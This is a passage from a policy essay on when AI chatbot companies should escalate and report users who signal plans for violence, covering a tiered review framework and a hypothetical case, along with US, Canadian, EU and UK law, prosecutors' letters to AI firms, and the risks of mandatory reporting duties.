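OpenAI lacked the third level in 2025, when it apparently had to choose between an emergency report and a ban. It is unclear whether Van Rootselaar's messages would have reached that level, because the public knows only that she described violent scenarios, which novelists also do.

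Daniel reached the fourth level when he asked for help choosing a time and place, having already said that other people would die. A reviewer should read his conversation within the hour. If he has called his mother and says he has dropped the idea, the reviewer could reasonably consult a specialist before reporting him to the police. If he is still asking about the time and place, or has gone silent, the company should report him. It should tell the police that his brother died three weeks ago and that he has spoken of his mother as a reason to live, so that officers have something to talk to him about.

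### Law and pressure in 2026

American law allows the fourth level more clearly than the third. Technology companies generally can't give the government a user's private messages without a judge's permission, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. This exception helps explain why OpenAI's test uses the word "imminent". A company that wanted to consult police about a less immediate danger might need a change in the law or the user's consent, perhaps through its terms of service. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies.

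The European Union goes further and requires some reports. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. This applies to likely future crimes as well as past ones, and the danger need not be imminent. Lawyers disagree over whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

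Many standalone chatbots in Britain fall outside the Online Safety Act, and in July 2026 Dukić and colleagues were still asking the government to extend the act's safety duties to them. That change wouldn't in itself require companies to report a planned attack, because the act's duty to report to the authorities concerns child sexual exploitation and abuse.

Canada has kept up its pressure on OpenAI since the February meeting. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). In April, Florida authorities opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI denies responsibility.

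On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for stronger safeguards against gun violence. They want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to report serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The letters have no legal force, and the prosecutors have so far only requested meetings. Including crisis teams is a good idea because some users need a clinician more than a police officer. But the proposal focuses on firearms, and a company that did the same could miss someone planning an attack by other means.

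The prosecutors also complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police to users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it does notify them when the risk is imminent and credible, but it wrote that rule itself and can change it. Marple would replace this discretion with a legal duty to file suspicious-activity reports, like those banks file on possible financial crimes. Such a duty could lead companies to report too many users. American banks file more than four million of these reports a year, partly because they face penalties for missing a criminal and few for reporting an innocent customer. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that police can do little with reports that aren't timely, relevant and actionable.

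Zadig objects on constitutional grounds that if the law makes companies search for threats on behalf of the police, courts may treat them as agents of the government and their searches as unreasonable. Congress has largely avoided this problem with child abuse images by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. A law on threats could do the same, and could limit the duty to cases where a human reviewer has concluded that someone seriously intends to kill. A company could then escape the duty by employing fewer reviewers, so the law would also have to make companies publish how many conversations they flag, how many of those a person reads, and how long flagged conversations wait for review.
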